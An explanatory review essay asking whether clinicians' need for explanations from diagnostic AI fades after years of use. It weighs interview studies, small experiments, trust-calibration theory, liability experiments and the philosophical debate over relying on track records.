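# Do clinicians' explanation needs change after long use of a mostly correct diagnostic AI?

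## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A diagnostic AI is software that suggests a diagnosis, marks a suspected finding or gives a risk score, which a clinician may accept or reject. Most such systems use machine-learning models whose workings no person can follow step by step, and clinicians new to one often want explanations. Few researchers have directly studied whether clinicians still want or need explanations after years of using a system that is usually right.

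Suppose a radiologist reads about thirty chest films a day. On her first day with a diagnostic AI, it marks a patch in the right lung that she had passed over. She does not know how often it is wrong, on which findings, or whether the developers trained it on patients like hers. She wants to know why it marked this patch and whether it is accurate in general. Four years later, it marks a patch in the same place. She has now seen more than twenty thousand of its outputs and knows that it tends to mistake nipple shadows and electrocardiogram leads for disease. She recognises a nipple shadow and moves on. If she wants to know anything that day, it may be something she would not have thought to ask at the start, such as whether last month's update changed how the software handles calcified nodules.

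She is an invented reader, but real ones have also reached their fourth year of using diagnostic AI. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with eleven radiologists who had each used chest X-ray AI for four years. The typical errors above come from those interviews.

### What appears on the screen

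The simplest output is a label, such as "pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) or just "abnormal". Many systems add a score for how strongly the model predicts that label. A heat map colours the regions of the image that most influenced the result. An alert appears without a request, for instance when monitoring software computes that a patient on a ward is likely to get worse.

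*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a tool in which people reading joint X-rays enter their own diagnosis before they see the model's yes-or-no answer, a confidence percentage and a heat map. The percentage is |2p − 1|, where p is the model's output probability, so it rises as p moves away from 0.5 in either direction. A p of 0.5 appears as 0%, and a p of 0.9 or 0.1 appears as 80%. A clinician would be wrong to read "80%" as an 80% chance of disease.

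An explanation requires a further calculation beyond the prediction, so it can be poor even when the prediction is good. A wrong prediction can also come with a convincing explanation. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed intensive-care clinicians a prototype that listed patients at risk of deterioration and the three factors that contributed most to each prediction. The researchers computed those factors by two methods. For one patient, whose prediction was correct, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the factors from the other method did.

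### Reasons for one output and facts about the whole system

A case-level explanation is information about why the system gave a particular output for a particular patient, such as a heat map, a list of influential factors or a set of similar past cases. System-level information covers the system as a whole, including its accuracy for each finding, training data, purpose and known weaknesses.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives an example of a case-level explanation. A team building software to predict cerebral palsy in infants showed a clinician, Hanne, only a total risk of 1%. She looked troubled, although the figure agreed with the clinicians' own conclusion. The developers later graphed the prediction for each five-second window so that she could look at the snippets the software had flagged and judge them herself. She said this gave her a way to decide whether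 to trust the prediction in each case. This surprised the developers, who had assumed that clinicians wanted technical explanations of the model's inner workings.

The clearest example of a need for system-level information comes from pathology. *Hello AI* (Winter and Wilcox, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasoning behind single predictions, the pathologists wanted information about the system's known strengths and limits and what its designers had optimised it to do. They compared this with what a doctor knows about a colleague before asking for a second opinion.

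Clinicians tend to ask both what caused a particular result and what data the system was trained on. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, surveyed Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021 and received 47 answers. About 75% said that knowing what in the image had caused the risk score would help them, to a high or somewhat high degree, to judge how far to trust it. About 77% said the same about knowing which training data the developers had used, but only 36% said so about knowing the underlying code or algorithms.

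The distinction matters here because a clinician can learn a system's weak spots once and remember them, at least until the developer updates the software or the patient population changes, while the reason for an output is new with every patient. A confidence score doesn't fit neatly into either kind of information, since it concerns one patient but gives no reason.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

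*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with automated systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. In ordinary speech, a doctor who "trusts the AI" both believes in it and does what it suggests. In the review, trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the person follows the system. People's beliefs about a system shape their trust, and trust shapes their intention to use it, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

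*From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 radiologists, one of whom said that even an accurate AI would go unused if it took ten minutes per scan. The paper adds, from earlier work, that a radiologist may personally trust a tool but not use it until the hospital has formally validated it. People can also follow a system for reasons other than trust. A radiologist interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong described doctors who accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong because they are afraid to argue with it.

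In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone and then with a model's estimate. They measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is the distance a clinician's estimate moves towards the model's, divided by the original gap between the two. A clinician who first guesses 200 days, sees a model estimate of 220 and settles on 213 has a weight of 13/20, or 0.65, which was the average in the study. A weight of 0 means that the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means that the clinician adopted its estimate. The researchers measured trust separately, by questionnaire.

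Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust." Overtrust may lead people to misuse the system, and distrust may lead them to leave a useful one alone. Lee and See also use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in capability. A clinician's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a mediocre system about as much as an excellent one. It has high functional specificity if she trusts the software's pneumothorax detection but doubts its tuberculosis detection, because it is good at one and bad at the other. Without functional specificity, her trust can match the software's average reliability but be too high or too low for every finding.

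The same review sorts the information on which trust rests into performance (what the system does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record, meaning the system's past successes and failures as a clinician knows them, is performance information. A case-level explanation offers a view of process. People infer one from the other, since a long run of correct results suggests a sound method, and much of the argument about explanations is about whether that inference can replace them. Lee and See give some reason for caution, because trust that rests on a single basis can be volatile. One basis also doesn't take over from another in a fixed order. In one field study, operators adapting to new technology went from trial and error to understanding and finally to faith. In a later experiment the order was reversed, and faith mattered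 early.

### What "mostly correct" can mean

"Usually right" is an imprecise standard for calibration because it can refer to several measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it.

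Suppose that 10 of 1,000 chest films show a certain disease and that the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 9 of the 10 diseased films and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 films, so it is mostly correct. Yet only 9 of its 108 flags are right, about one in twelve, while 891 of the 892 films it doesn't flag are free of the disease. A radiologist who works with it will learn that its flags are usually false alarms and its negative results are nearly always right. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 films show the disease, the same software flags 180 of them and 80 healthy ones, so 69% of its flags are right. The track record a clinician sees therefore depends on how common the disease is among the patients as much as on the software.

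### What clinicians ask for and what would help them

Expressed demand means the explanations that clinicians say they want or choose to open. Functional need means the explanations that would improve their decisions, whether or not they ask for them. The survey of Swedish radiologists measured expressed demand. Measuring functional need requires comparing decisions made with and without the explanation.

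In the last stage of their ultrasound study, Nicolson and colleagues added explanations that compared parts of each image with images from the model's training. The model's estimate alone had cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations brought it to 14.3 days, a change too small to distinguish from chance with ten clinicians. Confidence rose slightly, and some clinicians did worse than with the estimate alone. Those who later called the explanations helpful had tended to improve, so the clinicians judged their own benefit fairly well in this study. But none of the information collected beforehand, including age, clinical experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would improve.

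A hospital that treats demand for explanations as need could remove a feature its clinicians still need. Suppose its software logs each time a radiologist opens a heat map, and over a year the count falls from thirty a day to two. A manager concludes that the radiologists have outgrown explanations and removes the feature. But if the heat map tends to highlight a rib or a pacemaker lead in the few cases the software gets wrong, looking at it would have exposed the error, and the radiologists need it as much as they did on the first day. Demand can also exceed need. Newcomers may ask for explanations that don't improve their decisions, and in that case a fall in demand does not harm their patients.

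### Years with the software and years in medicine

Familiarity with the system is time spent using this particular AI, while clinical experience is time spent practising medicine. The eleven radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed had all used chest X-ray AI for four years, but their time in radiology ranged from 5 to 33 years. One of them remarked that newly graduated doctors are more likely to accept the AI's output without question, which is about clinical experience. Another said that with use they learn where the AI often goes wrong and recheck those findings more carefully, which is about familiarity.

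Rahman and colleagues do not separate the effects of user expertise and familiarity. They conclude that explanations matter most for establishing initial trust and become less important as both grow. Their 14 interviewees were intensive-care doctors and nurses, none of whom reported having used an AI-driven decision tool, so the study's evidence about long use consists of their expectations. Some thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do, but that compares people at different career stages. Eleven expected factors such as repeated exposure and consistent performance to shape their trust, but trusting a tool more is not the same as needing less explanation.

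Confusing seniority with familiarity with the AI can produce a wrong answer from good data. Suppose a hospital surveys its staff on the morning it installs a new system, and the consultants ask for fewer explanations than the trainees do. An analyst who confuses the two would report that the need for explanations fades with use, although no one has used the system yet. Following the trainees for four years would not separate the two either, because they would gain four years of medical experience along with four years of experience with the AI.

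### The possible answers

Clinicians' need for explanations may fade, so that after enough correct outputs, explanations would neither interest them nor improve their decisions. Rahman and colleagues expect something close to this. Högberg and colleagues suspected that the strong demand for explanations in their survey partly reflected unease about a new technology and would change as hospitals got used to it.

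Clinicians may instead come to need different kinds of explanation. A radiologist in her fourth year with the software no longer asks why it marked a nipple shadow, but she may want to know how the new version performs, or why its reading differs from hers on a film she feels sure about.

There is also reason to think that explanation needs stay the same. Hanne wanted to judge the flagged snippets because she would have to answer for the final decision, and she would still have to answer for it however good the AI's track record was.

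The remaining possibility is that demand fades while functional need stays. Clinicians would stop asking for explanations because the system is nearly always right, and so stop looking at information that could show them when it is wrong. The main reason to take this possibility seriously is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers could not use a survey to distinguish this outcome from a real decline in need, because clinicians would sincerely report in both cases that they no longer need explanations. Distinguishing them would require a test of how well long-term users decide with and without explanations.

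## What clinicians use explanations for

Whether years of good results can replace explanations depends on what clinicians use the explanations for. They use them to decide whether to trust a system at all, to check its output for one patient, to settle a disagreement with it, to learn medicine, and to justify a decision to patients, colleagues or a court. A radiologist who knows that her software reads 97 of every 100 films correctly may need no other reason to trust it in general, but she can't tell from that figure whether it has misread today's film.

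### Requests for explanation before machine learning

Developers and doctors were discussing explanations long before today's diagnostic AI. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that used if-then rules to advise physicians on bacterial infections. An early version had a simple command for displaying a rule, and over the next two years explanation became a major focus of the project. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) wrote that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain itself. At first, this belief rested largely on the developers' intuition.

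In *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed physicians, who gave high ratings to a program's ability to explain its advice. The survey is a good record of what physicians with little or no familiarity with such systems said they wanted. They had no years of experience with MYCIN, which Shortliffe had helped build, because it never entered clinical use.

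The physicians also had a different kind of explanation in mind. MYCIN could display the rules it had applied, and physicians could object to any they thought were medically wrong. A neural network contains no such rules, and its heat map or list of influential factors may misrepresent how it reached its output. Physicians' high ratings of explanations in 1981 therefore don't necessarily apply to heat maps.

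### Deciding whether to trust the system

A clinician meeting a new system has no track record to go on and has to judge it by other means. The 21 pathologists in *Hello AI*, the interview study by Winter and Wilcox, were in this position when they asked for facts about a prostate cancer system as a whole. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, a follow-up by the same team, sort those facts into four kinds:

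- **Capabilities and limitations:** how well the system does overall and on cases that people find hard.
- **Functionality:** what information it uses, for example whether it has the patient's history.
- **Medical point of view:** who supplied the correct answers for its training data, and whether it grades cancers severely or leniently.
- **Design objective:** what its developers optimised, such as finding every tumour or avoiding false alarms.

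Experience could supply some of this. A pathologist who compares her grades with the system's for a year may well notice that it grades leniently. She could use it for ten years without learning who labelled its training slides, though by then she may not care if she only wanted to know so she could guess how good the system would be. One pathologist in the follow-up study said they might have been more willing to ignore the model if they hadn't known how well it agreed with specialists.

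The interviews in *Hello AI* all took place around the time the pathologists first saw the predictions, so they show only what clinicians want to know at the start. The pathologists may have had other questions a year later. Even the first requests can be unreliable. Sporsem, Finserås and Strümke (2025) studied the developers of cerebral palsy software at a Norwegian hospital and found that clinicians struggled to say what explanations they needed until they had used the software. The developers did better by starting with minimal explanations and adding to them as clinicians reacted.

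Some evidence suggests that clinicians regard a track record as enough for general trust. In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), an interview study that included intensive-care and emergency clinicians, familiar measures such as sensitivity and specificity mattered when clinicians first decided whether to adopt a tool. A critical factor in continued use was whether the tool had repeatedly been right about their own patients. People don't always describe their own habits accurately in interviews, though.

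Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, measured trust before a tutorial, after it, and after a short period of use. Their 20 participants, from seven Dutch hospitals, looked for lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer) on CT scans. The tutorial used three example scans to describe the software's strengths and pitfalls, and half the participants also received questions and feedback. Each radiologist then read seven scans, first alone and then with the software's findings, and could change the first assessment. Half saw only the marked nodules, a benign or malignant label and a confidence level. The other half also saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location as an explanation.

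The researchers tested the radiologists' understanding of the software with 11 questions. The average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it, and the two tutorials were about equally effective. Scores did not improve significantly further after the radiologists read seven scans with the software. A short explanation of the whole system thus taught them something that brief use did not, but seven scans are far too few to show what they would learn from long use.

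Trust, measured with a separate questionnaire, did not change significantly in the group as a whole, but it fell between the tutorial and the end of the session among the radiologists who saw explanations. Some of them had noticed that the software gave different malignancy predictions for nodules with the same listed characteristics. Ewals and colleagues had expected explanations to raise trust, but they point out that the fall may have been appropriate, because the model may really have been inconsistent.

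Two expert radiologists, not the model, had written the listed characteristics, and the participants did not know this. The model may have responded to image details that were not on the list, so two nodules with similar explanations could have differed in ways that affected its output. The experiment therefore can't show whether the participants' trust became better calibrated. It does show that clinicians can use explanations as evidence against a system, and may find faults that they would not have noticed from its verdicts alone.

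The loss of trust had no detectable effect on reliance. Across 140 readings, the radiologists changed their follow-up advice 12 times after seeing the software's output, and neither the explanations nor the type of tutorial significantly affected how often they changed an assessment. With ten people in each group, the study could have detected only large effects.

For general trust, then, a good track record is a plausible replacement for explanations, provided that the clinician has an accurate idea of it.

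### Checking the output for one patient

A track record shows how often the software is right, but not whether a particular output is right. A clinician can narrow this down by keeping a finer record. If she knows that most of the software's errors involve calcified nodules, she can check those more closely and the rest less closely. But the software gets some calcified nodules right, and she still can't tell from the record which ones.

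How much help a clinician needs from an explanation depends on whether she can see the evidence for herself. In the Dutch experiment, the software marked where it had found a nodule, and a radiologist could look there and decide whether one was present. She could not check the malignancy estimate this way. Ewals and colleagues chose scans from 2008 to 2015 because they needed to know what had happened to the patients over the following five years.

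Hanne, the clinician who wanted more than a total risk score for cerebral palsy, was somewhere in between. She could not check the score itself, but she could watch the video snippets the software had flagged and apply her knowledge of how infants move. She would still have needed the snippets to check the software's prediction for an individual infant, however good its track record was.

Clinicians do not always check explanations carefully. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports on workshops and a pilot study in which clinicians said that case-level explanations increased their trust, particularly when the factors shown agreed with their clinical knowledge. They also found the graphics confusing and slow to use in a busy setting, especially when they had to work out how several factors had combined to produce a diagnosis. Agreement with clinical knowledge is a weak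 test of a prediction, because an explanation can list all the expected factors even when the prediction is wrong. Experiments can test whether explanations help clinicians find errors in practice.

The need to check also varies over the course of an illness. In *It Is a Moving Process*, Corti, Oltmans and colleagues (2024) worked with 16 clinicians who treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. They mapped a patient's path through care and asked what the clinicians would want from explanations along the way. The clinicians' purposes changed over time, as did the content they wanted and how relevant an explanation was. To take an invented example, a doctor might want to know at diagnosis which features of the scan pointed to this disease and not a similar one, and a year later which breathing tests had led the software to predict a faster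 decline.

This change follows the course of the patient's illness, while familiarity grows as the doctor uses the software. A doctor in her fourth year with the system still meets newly diagnosed patients, and each one starts the sequence again, so these needs would recur however good the system's track record was. They could also mislead a researcher who compared a clinic full of new patients with one that mostly follows existing ones, because demand for explanations could differ even if the doctors had used the software for equally long.

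### Settling a disagreement

Clinicians probably care most about explanations when they disagree with the AI, and a recent study of HIV care appears to confirm this. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed a prototype to 16 staff at a clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The prototype displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment stops suppressing the virus, and listed the factors that influenced the prediction. Wu and colleagues conclude that participants most often sought explanations only when the AI's prediction differed from their own clinical knowledge.

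The study's results support this much less firmly than its conclusion suggests. The passage reporting the finding quotes one clinician, who said they might click for an explanation if the AI's rating did not match their own feeling about a patient, and probably would not if it did. The same clinician had little interest in how the model weighted its factors. The study does not count how many participants agreed and has no record of clicks.

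The prototype could not have produced a true disagreement either, because no model was running during the sessions. It was a static display of three invented cases with risk levels that the researchers had fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some remarks may reflect participants' general ideas about AI more than their reactions to the explanations. The finding is best treated as one clinician's reasonable guess about their own future behaviour.

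If the guess is right, a clinician would open few explanations from a system that nearly always agreed with her, but might still want them badly when it disagreed. Her total use of explanations would depend on how often they disagreed as well as how long she had used the system.

A good track record can help settle a disagreement between a clinician and the software, but less than it may seem. Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, the software does so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the software is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and only the radiologist is right in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. If she always deferred to the software, she would therefore be right in 9.5 of every 14 disagreements, or about 68%. To work this out she also has to know her own accuracy, which few clinicians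 do.

Cai and colleagues ran into this difficulty with their prostate cancer system. Pathologists could not turn standard accuracy figures into a plan for using it, partly because they did not know how their own performance compared with the model's on particular kinds of cases. The developers had measured both across four grade groups and found that the model was especially good at separating the lowest two, where pathologists tended to grade too high. They therefore advised pathologists who are unsure between grade 1 and grade 2 to consider the AI's suggestion carefully when it chooses grade 1.

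Twenty pathologists then graded biopsies over eight weeks, with a short reminder of the training material each week. Of the 17 who gave feedback at the end, many said this advice was the most valuable part of their training, specifically for cases where they disagreed with the AI. Only nine of the 17 mentioned it when asked what they remembered. With AI assistance, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, and the other eight graded 72% correctly. Without AI assistance, the two groups did about equally well (71% and 69%), so the nine probably weren't just better pathologists. But they may have paid more attention to the AI, and the researchers made this comparison only after the study ended.

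The advice is a track record that the developers compiled, broken down by type of case and shown alongside the pathologists' own. It gives no reason for any single output, but it can do much of what a clinician wants from an explanation during a disagreement. Probably few clinicians could compile such a record from memory.

### Choosing what to do next

Some of the HIV clinicians wanted explanations to help them decide how to intervene, which has little to do with whether the AI was right. One said they could judge a patient's risk from the viral load alone and needed something to intervene on. If the explanation attributed part of the risk to homelessness, this clinician would ask a social worker to look for housing. A good track record cannot replace this use of explanations, because even a perfectly accurate risk score would not identify what to intervene on.

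An explanation may not supply one either. The prototype's explanations estimated which factors had influenced the model's prediction, and a factor can influence a prediction without causing the outcome. The explanations were also limited to the developers' training data, which did not capture housing or income, although the participants regarded both as central to whether treatment would succeed.

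### Learning medicine

A trainee may want an explanation so that she can learn to make the diagnosis herself. Suppose the software reports a small pneumothorax that she cannot see. If it outlines the faint line at the edge of the collapsed lung, she may find a similar line unaided on the next film. The software's track record matters because she should not learn from software that is often wrong, but knowing that an answer is right doesn't show her how to reach it. She may still learn something from answers alone, by comparing many films with reliable labels.

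A radiologist's need for this kind of explanation should fade as she becomes more skilled, even if she switches software every year.

Explanations of a model do not always teach medicine well. MYCIN's rules were statements about infections that a student could learn. Cai and colleagues, however, told pathologists that their model had learned to associate visual patterns with diseases without explicit training in biology, so it could behave strangely. For example, it might label one half of a single gland cancerous and the other half healthy. A student who took a heat map of that output as a lesson would learn something false.

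Experienced clinicians can also learn, though mostly about their own habits. Some pathologists in the eight-week study said the training material had made them aware that they tended to grade certain cancers too high.

### Justifying a decision

The clinicians in *What Clinicians Want* saw explainability mainly as a way to justify their decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. The HIV clinicians similarly felt unable to justify acting on a risk score without knowing how the system had calculated it. A doctor who starts a treatment with serious side effects because of a risk score has to tell the patient why. The doctor can say that the system is usually right, but that reason isn't specific to the patient, and a colleague who has never used the system hasn't seen how often it is right.

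What counts as a good justification depends on who is asking. The regulators who took part in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* mainly wanted to know that clinicians could work with the explanations safely and effectively. They showed little interest in how the AI had reached a decision in a specific case.

Courts are the hardest audience to convince, and researchers have begun to test what persuades jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment that a team from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants, acting as jurors, read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed on a CT scan that the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had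 flagged it, and in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

Nearly 75% of participants decided that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care to the patient, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. The AI's output and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the procedure. A hospital could introduce second readings without changing its software, although reading every scan twice takes time. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

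The experiment did not vary whether the radiologist had seen an explanation, so it can't show whether one would have helped in court. In the same team's earlier work with this hypothetical case, participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when they learned the AI's error rate. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC that people tend to believe AI is more accurate than it is, which may be why they blame a radiologist who contradicts it. An error rate gives jurors a reason to think that a careful doctor might have doubted the AI. The effect would probably weaken as systems improve, since a very low error rate would make the doctor's doubt harder to defend.

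Participants in the earlier work were also less likely to find the radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in experiments with lay jurors in the United States. They note that court-appointed experts determine liability in some other legal systems. Where jurors decide, a clinician has a legal motive to follow the AI whether or not she trusts it. If she overrules it, she will want a justification specific to the patient, and a long record of the AI being right would count against her.

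## The argument that a good track record replaces explanations

If clinicians ask for explanations mostly to decide whether they can trust a system, a long run of good results should eventually make the explanations unnecessary. The full argument has five steps:

1. With use, clinicians learn how often the system is right and on which kinds of case.
2. Their trust comes to rest on that record.
3. They wanted explanations mainly to settle whether to trust the system.
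4. So their demand for explanations falls.
5. Neither they nor their patients lose anything important as a result.

Demand could fall even if clinicians never learned the record accurately. A radiologist who opens heat maps only to decide whether to trust her software will stop opening them once she believes it is nearly always right, even if she is wrong. Accurate learning matters for step 5, because if she is mistaken about where the software fails, the heat maps she ignores might have corrected her. Step 4 concerns expressed demand and step 5 concerns functional need, so even a well-documented fall in demand would not show that clinicians lose nothing without explanations.

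### A forecast by intensive-care staff

Rahman and colleagues give the clearest recent statement of the argument. They expect explanations to matter less over time because "learned usefulness" takes precedence. Learned usefulness is what people have found a tool does for them, as opposed to perceived usefulness, which is what they expect it to do.

None of the 14 intensive-care clinicians interviewed had used AI-driven decision support, so their comments about long use were predictions. Each gave one interview and looked at a desktop prototype. Eleven had used simpler decision-support software, and the other three worked with paper charts.

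Only two participants linked the need for explanations to experience, and the nurse quoted on this point meant seniority, not familiarity with a tool. The eleven who linked trust to repeated exposure and consistent performance came closer to the argument. But the doctor quoted there said that both "having that explainable element" and successful use of earlier tools would influence their views, and so seems to have expected both to help. None of the themes in the paper's tables is about needing fewer explanations after using the same tool for longer. Rahman and colleagues draw that conclusion in their discussion, by applying a model of trust from management research.

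Other parts of the interviews support the idea that trust rests on results. Six participants trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse would take an alarm seriously even if the explanation was "not that great". A doctor said they would have to trust a system more quickly if someone had shown that it always beat the clinicians in a hospital like theirs. But other people would have compiled that record, and a hospital could give it to staff on the first day. If such a record is enough for trust, staff may not need explanations for that purpose even at the start, and years of use would add little.

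Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose only cases that the prototype predicted correctly, partly to see whether clinicians would reject a correct prediction because of an imperfect explanation. The study therefore provides no evidence about wrong predictions, which an explanation might help a clinician catch. The researchers call for work on plausible predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

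### The trust model behind the forecast

*Why do users trust algorithms?* (Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues, 2022) reviews 72 articles, largely from management and business journals. Its model separates the influences on trust that matter most when people first encounter an algorithm from those that matter most after significant use.

They propose that trust first depends on a person's general willingness to trust technology, on perceived usefulness, and on qualities that people also look for in one another, such as competence, fairness and transparency. Later it depends on familiarity, on what colleagues and other people say about the algorithm, and on qualities that people look for in a tool, such as reliability, predictability and learned usefulness. The basis of trust changes because new users treat the algorithm somewhat like a person, who might be unfair or secretive, but come to treat it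 as a tool and take it for granted as they build it into their work.

The model lists transparency among the early influences and learned usefulness among the later ones, so it seems to support Rahman and colleagues' conclusion. But Cabiddu and colleagues propose these relationships for others to test. They say that when each influence matters most is an empirical question, and they ask for studies that follow users over time. They also had managers and business analysts in mind as users, few of whom have a doctor's duty to an individual patient.

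The model is also about what makes people trust an algorithm, and a clinician could still want explanations for other reasons after transparency stopped affecting her trust. Even on trust, the two lists overlap, because Cabiddu and colleagues say people judge an algorithm over time partly by its process, which in Lee and See's terms means how a system works.

Familiarity can also lower trust. Cabiddu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trust in AI embedded in other software started high and fell when the software disappointed its users. Diagnostic AI often runs inside the software a hospital already uses for images or records. A clinician who trusts it too much at first might become more interested in explanations during her first year, after seeing it make mistakes.

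### Two other studies of familiarity

Heart specialists have also predicted that trust will grow with use. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that predicts decompensation, a serious worsening of heart failure. Eight of the 15 had no experience of AI at work, and nobody had used the prototype in practice. Each saw three explanations of the same prediction:

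- a bar chart of how much each laboratory value had contributed to the risk
- a table of changes in those values that would lower the predicted risk
- a short rule based on two of the values

Five participants said that building trust is a long process that depends on continuous use, and that explanations can help this process but not replace it. The interviews do not support the reverse claim, that use can replace explanations. All 15 participants thought explanations added value to the tool.

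The interviews suggest that demand for explanations could also fall because clinicians learn to predict them. Ten participants found the two-value rule too simple to add much, and one complained, "I already knew that." Many were unsurprised that the bar chart ranked a familiar blood marker of heart strain first. After a few hundred patients, a cardiologist might be able to guess what the chart shows and stop opening it for that reason. Her clicks would fall even if her trust had not changed, so a fall in clicks alone could not confirm that the AI's track record was the cause.

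Some participants wanted the depth of explanation to vary with the case. One wanted to see the bar chart by default and open the table only when they needed more detail, and another wanted to add the other explanations if a prediction was not immediately convincing. Like the HIV clinician who expected to open explanations only in a disagreement, these participants would probably still want the detail for surprising cases after years of use.

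*How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing software is linked to wanting explanations. The 58 participants, 28 of them students, took short quizzes on office programs and web browsers. For each kind of software, they also chose how detailed they would like explanations of its functions to be, on a five-level scale. Quiz score and preferred detail were almost uncorrelated, at −0.07 for office software and −0.03 for browsers, where 0 means no trend and −1 means that detail fell perfectly in step with knowledge. In office software, however, people who knew more tended to prefer simpler forms of explanation, such as short texts over videos (−0.49).

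If familiarity made explanations unnecessary, knowledgeable users might want less detail, but the survey by Obaidi and colleagues is a weak test of this. With about 50 participants, it could easily have missed a true correlation of −0.2, and more than half of them reached the top category in the browser quiz, which left little variation to study. The explanations also differed from diagnostic ones, since a description of how to insert an image does not help anyone decide whether a diagnosis is right. The survey measured knowledge only once, and Obaidi and colleagues recommend following users as they gain experience.

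### The philosophical case for relying on results

Philosophers have asked whether clinicians would be justified in relying on a good record without explanations, which is a different question from whether they will. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this debate and found no consensus and no trend over time. They treat the philosopher Alex John London as a figurehead for those who put accuracy first. Luciano Floridi, on the other side, wants to add explainability to the established principles of biomedical ethics.

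London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard of explanation that critics set for AI. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why it stabilises mood. In London's view, rigorous testing of a treatment's results justifies its use, and those results are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London also points out that choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it harms patients through missed diseases or unnecessary tests.

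Critics reply that the comparison with drugs is loose. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which of her patient's characteristics she weighed, and can hesitate if the trials included few people like him. A drug's effect also tends to carry over from one hospital to another, but a model's accuracy may not. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in an AI's training data, and that a plausible explanation does not guarantee that a system will work in a new hospital. Even on their view, then, clinicians need information about the system as a whole in addition to its track record.

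London's case is strongest when a hospital has to choose between an accurate model that nobody can follow and a simpler, less accurate one. Blackman and Veerapen make a similar argument mathematically. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't be more accurate than the best model overall. But many diagnostic systems compute a heat map or a list of factors after making the prediction, which doesn't reduce accuracy. Accuracy is therefore no reason for a hospital to remove heat maps from software its radiologists have used for four years. Rigorous testing also doesn't justify a radiologist's own impression of how often the software is right, which may differ from the test results.

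Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanations generated by a second program cannot justify trust in an algorithm. Suppose that nobody can follow how algorithm A classifies skin lesions, so developers build a second program, P, that explains A's classifications in terms of a lesion's size, shape and colour. A doctor who reads P's explanation cannot be sure that it includes everything that affected them unless she also understands P. She would then need a third program to explain P, which would raise the same problem.

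Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if there is good evidence that the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. They call this view computational reliabilism.

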